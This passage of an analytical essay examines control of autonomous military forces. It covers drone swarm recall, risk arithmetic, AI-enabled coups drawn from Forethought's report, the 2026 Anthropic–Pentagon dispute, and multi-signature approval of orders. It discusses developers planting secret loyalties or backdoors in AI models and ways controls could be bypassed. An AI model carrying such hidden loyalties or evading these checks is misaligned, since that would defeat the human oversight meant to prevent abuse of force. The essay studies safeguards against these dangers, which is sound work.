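In their fictional example, an unconscious soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep rescue aircraft away, so his commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him with a recommendation.

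Dust on the track makes the vehicle more visible, so it slows down. This adds 2–3%, and the vehicle reports the change. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to consult the commander, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. Contact returns partway along the detour, and the commander approves it.

On a 40-minute journey, the detour goes over the limit by 48 seconds, and few commanders would want the vehicle to stop and wait with a wounded man inside. But losing its link gave the vehicle more freedom, and an enemy with a jammer could cause that deliberately. This hardly matters for an ambulance, but jamming an armed drone could expand the area in which it may attack. Orders to machines therefore need to separate reporting thresholds, which a machine may exceed if nobody answers, from hard limits, which a monitor enforces whether or not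 the link works.

The story is also weak evidence that mission command suits machines. In 2020, Robert Bunker judged that four of its main principles, including following the commander's intent and using initiative, only partly applied to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to "yes", two with qualifications, based on a story they made up. They accept that mutual trust does not apply, because a machine can't trust its commander.

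The Pentagon already uses the phrase "meaningful human command". DefenseScoop reports that Swarm Forge's request to companies said the systems would remain under such command, but also called for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling a swarm. It is not clear whether the Pentagon means the same thing by the phrase.

### Recalling and predicting a swarm

Giving machines this freedom makes them harder to recall. By the time a commander changes his mind, a machine may have left its planned route, lost contact, or passed part of its task to others. Hepworth and colleagues respond that continuous control also fails when the link is lost, so it is better to delegate in advance. That is partly right, but a closely supervised drone can turn back when it loses contact, while a drone under mission command is supposed to carry on.

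A swarm could make recall easier, however, if its members pass messages on. Suppose jamming leaves each of ten drones with an independent 10% chance of receiving a cancellation. The chance that at least one receives it is 65%, and that drone can relay it to the rest. If the commander has signed the cancellation, each drone should obey it immediately, without waiting for the swarm to agree. Relaying helps much less if a single jammer near the target blocks all ten drones at once, or blocks the messages between them.

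Giving drones more freedom also makes a group's behaviour harder to predict. If each of ten drones can choose among three actions, the group has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and testing each for a minute would take 41 days. The drones' choices also depend on the order in which messages arrive, which jamming can change. Swarm Forge calls for drones that can adjust, during a mission, the level of confidence required to identify a target, so they may behave differently in combat than in tests.

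Hepworth and colleagues reply that they want to shape a machine's decisions by giving it constraints and preferences based on the same legal, ethical and military considerations that guide its commander. They are not trying to predict what it will do, which may be impossible. Commanders would also train with the machines to learn their limits. Armies treat people in much the same way, since nobody can predict exactly what a lieutenant will do in the next hour. But copies of one program make the same mistakes, which lieutenants tend not to do.

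Limiting the risk each machine may take doesn't necessarily limit the risk from the group. If each drone may attack when it estimates a 1% risk of hitting a civilian, and the risks are independent, ten attacks carry a risk of almost 10% that at least one will hit a civilian, and 100 attacks carry a risk of 63%. A commander who will accept only a 1% risk for the whole operation has to set a limit of about 0.01% for each of the 100 drones, which may be so strict that none of them ever attacks.

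## Who can command a force without soldiers

Signed orders, formally verified software and monitors keep outsiders from commanding a machine, but they don't help if the rightful commander gives a criminal order. A general can sign an order to arrest the members of parliament as validly as any other order, and a drone that checks only the signature will carry it out.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, explains why replacing soldiers could make this more dangerous:

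1. Nobody can seize or abuse power alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to do what he says.
2. Soldiers sometimes refuse.
3. Machines obey whoever controls them.
4. So the more soldiers a force replaces with machines, the fewer people it takes to misuse that force.

The report is about AI that outperforms top human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and about robots that can fully replace soldiers. Today's drones can't fully replace soldiers because people still load, charge and launch them, so a plotter would still need some helpers. But a technician who charges batteries at an airfield may not know where the drones are going, while a soldier ordered to fire on a parliament can see what he is doing.

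### How many people must agree

Suppose a plot needs 20 unit commanders to obey, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If machines that the plotter controls directly do the work of 15 of those units, he needs only five commanders, and the chance that all of them obey is 59%. A smaller plot is also easier to keep secret. If each person he approaches has a 5% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 36% with 20 people and 77% with five.

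Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A country could therefore become vulnerable to a coup after automating only a small part of its military.

In practice, commanders watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to work out which side will win, because they want to avoid fighting their comrades. If all 20 commanders make the same choice, and they refuse one time in ten, the plotter has a 90% chance of getting enough of them, however many he needs. A human army is therefore a strong check only where officers expect each other to refuse. Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

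Armies have a mixed record of resisting coups. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. The count probably understates how reliable armies are, because it leaves out plots that collapsed when nobody would join.

### When soldiers refused

The Soviet coup of August 1991 is one of the clearest examples of refusal. The defence minister, the head of the KGB and other senior officials confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building with thousands of supporters outside. By most accounts, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit, which was supposed to lead an assault on the building, decided that it would be a massacre and refused to take part. Some tank crews went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed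 on its third day.

The plotters ran the army, the KGB and the police, so they could have sent authentic orders to an automated force. But they also hesitated, and accounts differ on whether anyone gave a final order to attack. A more determined group might have found another unit willing to attack.

Two other Soviet officers often appear in this argument. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the submarine B-59 to the surface near Cuba. According to an officer on board, the exhausted captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other accounts make the danger sound less immediate. The second officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass on a false missile warning in 1983.

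Each man doubted a conclusion that a captain or a computer had reached under pressure. Neither was refusing to help someone seize power, so their cases are better evidence for having a second person check a decision than for the claim that soldiers stop coups.

Research on protest movements bears more directly on that claim. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and were more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. The correlation may overstate the effect of these defections, since some soldiers may have changed sides because the government was already losing. Still, a government whose forces were all machines would not have to worry about soldiers changing sides. Forethought adds that strikes might also lose their effect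 if the new rulers could replace the strikers with AI.

### Soldiers who obeyed

However, soldiers often obey even terrible orders. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. A few refused to shoot, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed to protect some survivors, but by then most of the killing had happened.

Refusal also achieves little if someone else will carry out the order. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army cleared the city anyway, killing hundreds of people and perhaps many more. Rulers can make refusal less likely by paying their guards well, recruiting them from a loyal region or threatening their families.

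Soldiers also carry out most military coups. Machines that obeyed only the elected government would not join a colonel's mutiny, and they would not loot or take revenge on their own initiative. Replacing soldiers could make a coup less likely in a country where the army is the main threat to the government, but a country whose army has never attempted one would gain little protection against coups and would lose a check on its leaders.

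Soldiers are a limited safeguard because they refuse orders unpredictably, and sometimes too late. But a ruler who depends on them can't be sure they will obey, and that uncertainty may deter him from giving orders they might refuse.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

If soldiers are unreliable, engineers could try to build more reliable machines. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups. A machine can't be coerced by threats to its family or bribed with higher pay. If the training worked, every copy would refuse, which no one could guarantee of a human army.

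A machine would first have to recognise an illegal order. In 1991 the Soviet coup plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president had taken over his duties, as the constitution allowed. A law-following machine in Moscow would have had to decide whether this was true while Gorbachev's telephone lines were cut. Forethought raises the same problem for constitutional crises in which authorities disagree about what is legal. A leader with good lawyers, or a good AI adviser, could also prepare a justification to get past the machine's checks.

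Mistaken refusals are another problem. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is illegal, and that a machine refuses 99% of illegal orders and 1% of legal ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it will refuse about one illegal order and 100 legal ones. Commanders who find that 99% of refusals are mistakes will soon demand an override, and a plotter could use it too.

Forethought describes a less deliberate failure. In its scenario, a military facing a dangerous rival buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots would follow some illegal orders from the head of state, even if nobody involved was planning a coup.

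However well the rules for an autonomous force are written, someone must be able to change them, because laws change and drafters make mistakes that could be disastrous in a war. But if one official can change the rules with a signed update, a president can remove their restraint by ordering that official to do it. Law-following machines may still be worth building, but people would then dispute who approves the updates instead of who gives the orders.

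Forethought warns that AI developers could also build secret loyalties into their models. These are like the backdoors an intruder can plant, except that the hidden behaviour serves a particular person. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the most likely to do this. At present, training a model to deceive takes a lot of technical work and the deception is easy to discover, so giving a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very hard. If AI systems took over the research, a chief executive would no longer need engineers who might object, and could have one generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next until it reached military systems.

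Machines could also record every order and who signed it. These records would help a prosecutor, but only if an independent one remained after the coup. Sending copies to a court or a parliamentary committee as the orders went out would give some warning, but it would also create a very attractive target for spies.

### Suppliers and the Anthropic dispute

A company that builds or runs part of a force may have some control over it too. In 2026 this led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude.

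American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts.

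The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also expressed a concern close to Forethought's in a television interview replayed in WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026). He said the country needed to discuss oversight of a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot.

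Hegseth replied that the military must have unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned in a memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael later said that Anthropic had told a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission each time it wanted an exception to either of the two restrictions. If that is accurate, the arrangement would have worked very badly for any decision that had to be made in minutes.

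On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to WBUR, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran a day after the announcement. Continuing to use Claude is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but it supports the Pentagon's complaint that the military had come to depend on the company.

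Two courts then reached opposite results:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and again in her final judgment on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond first, and had misused a law about sabotage by "an adversary".
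- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused in April to suspend a parallel designation under another law. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

The rulings differ partly because the two laws differ. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic, whatever its motive, had done this by training Claude not to perform certain tasks. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation, and that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked. The courts do disagree on free speech, because the majority found that the Pentagon had acted over the contract, not the company's public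 statements.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

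### What a supplier can actually do

People arguing about a veto tend to mix up several kinds of control. A contract can forbid a use without physically preventing it. Training can make a model refuse a task, even on a computer with no outside connection. A company that runs a live service can switch it off.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and could not see what the Pentagon asked it. Changing a delivered model meant replacing it with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first. The government eventually backed away from its claim about backdoors and relied on its lack of trust in the company. Trust matters because tests can miss hidden behaviour, but the government conceded that this was equally true of other companies' models.

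A satellite provider has much more direct control. In 2022 Ukraine planned to attack Russian warships near Crimea with uncrewed boats that used Starlink, the satellite service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered coverage near Crimea switched off. Musk said that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. In both accounts, a private citizen in another country decided whether an attack could go ahead. Musk said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war, which is reasonable for a businessman but also gives a navy good reason not to depend on his permission.

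NSPM-11 is meant to end this kind of dependence. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or secretly alter military AI. The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Exceptions may last up to a year. Another clause calls for advanced models from several vendors.

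The best argument for this policy is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, says a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

However, taking control away from the supplier leaves all of it with the government, and the clause does not require a second official to agree before a president uses an automated force at home. The clause would allow such a requirement, because it restricts companies and adversaries, not courts or Congress.

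The dispute also exposes a weakness in one of Forethought's remedies. Forethought recommends putting limits on military AI into the supplier's terms of service, partly because a government can't change those terms by itself. But the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers instead, and Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised such concerns. Forethought also wants militaries to use several suppliers, so that no single developer can plant a secret loyalty in the whole force. That makes sense, but it makes each supplier's refusal less effective. If five suppliers each have an independent 50% chance of refusing to build something dangerous, the chance that all five refuse is about 3%.

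A supplier that trains its machines to refuse some orders, as a conscientious soldier might, now also faces a legal risk. The appeals court's reading would allow the government to treat that training as manipulation and exclude the supplier. The government could still ask for such refusals itself, but it would then be writing the rules meant to restrain it.

### Dividing the keys

Any sole holder of control is a risk, so the most promising remedy is to divide control among several holders. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges.

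Digital signatures make it technically simple to require more than one person to approve an order. The machine stores a public key for each of three people and carries out an order only if at least two of them have signed it. The same rule has to cover software updates, or one official could install a version that requires only one signature.

The number of signatures required matters a great deal. Suppose each key-holder, independently of the others, would approve 5% of bad orders and be unreachable 10% of the time.

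| Approvals required | Bad order goes through | Too few holders reachable for a good order |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of wrongly approving an order and a 10% chance of being unreachable. If two of three holders must approve, the chance of a wrong approval is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The same calculation with 0.1 and 0.9 gives a 2.8% chance that at least two are unreachable. Both risks are lower than with a single holder, as they were for the weapon that received its orders on three channels. Requiring both of two holders blocks more bad orders than a single holder does, but nearly doubles the risk that a good one gets stuck.

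As with those channels, the improvement depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose that 2% of bad orders come with a forged report that fools everyone, and that each holder still approves 5% of bad orders in total, with the rest of his mistakes independent of the others'. The two-of-three rule then lets through about 2.3% of bad orders, three times as many as before. If the holders always make the same mistakes, it lets through 5%, the same as a single holder would. Three officials who all consult the same AI adviser might come close to that. If all three work in one building, a single missile or power cut can make them all unreachable.

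The worst kind of dependence is when key-holders depend on the leader. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order that evening. If a leader can replace any key-holder who refuses a bad order, and each candidate has a 5% chance of agreeing, he has a 64% chance of finding one who agrees among 20 candidates. The holders therefore need different employers, and at least one should have a job that the leader can't take away. A judge or a member of the opposition might qualify, though either could be bribed or threatened.

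Requiring several people to approve an order suits decisions that can wait, such as deploying armed machines inside the country or changing the rules on whom they obey. It would not work for a ship with 30 seconds to stop a missile. A geofence, for example, could keep the machines out of the capital until two of three key holders signed an order to open it. A warship's crew could still use its automatic defences without being able to send armed robots into parliament.

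Stopping a force could require fewer signatures than starting it. If any one of three key holders can cancel an operation, a bad operation continues only if all three are corrupt, slow or out of contact. But if each holder independently has a 5% chance of cancelling a good operation by mistake, there is a 14% chance that at least one will, and an enemy could cancel an operation by stealing a single key. Those risks may be acceptable for armed robots on the streets of one's own capital, where stopping them by mistake is usually safer than letting them continue by mistake, but they would be much harder to accept in the middle of a war.

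A force can also divide its machines so that no group of key-holders commands enough of them to take over. Rulers have long divided human forces this way, keeping a separate guard or police force to balance the army. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that such rival forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can provoke a coup by officers who expect to lose power. Separate robot forces would also need different software and suppliers, or one disloyal developer could command them all.
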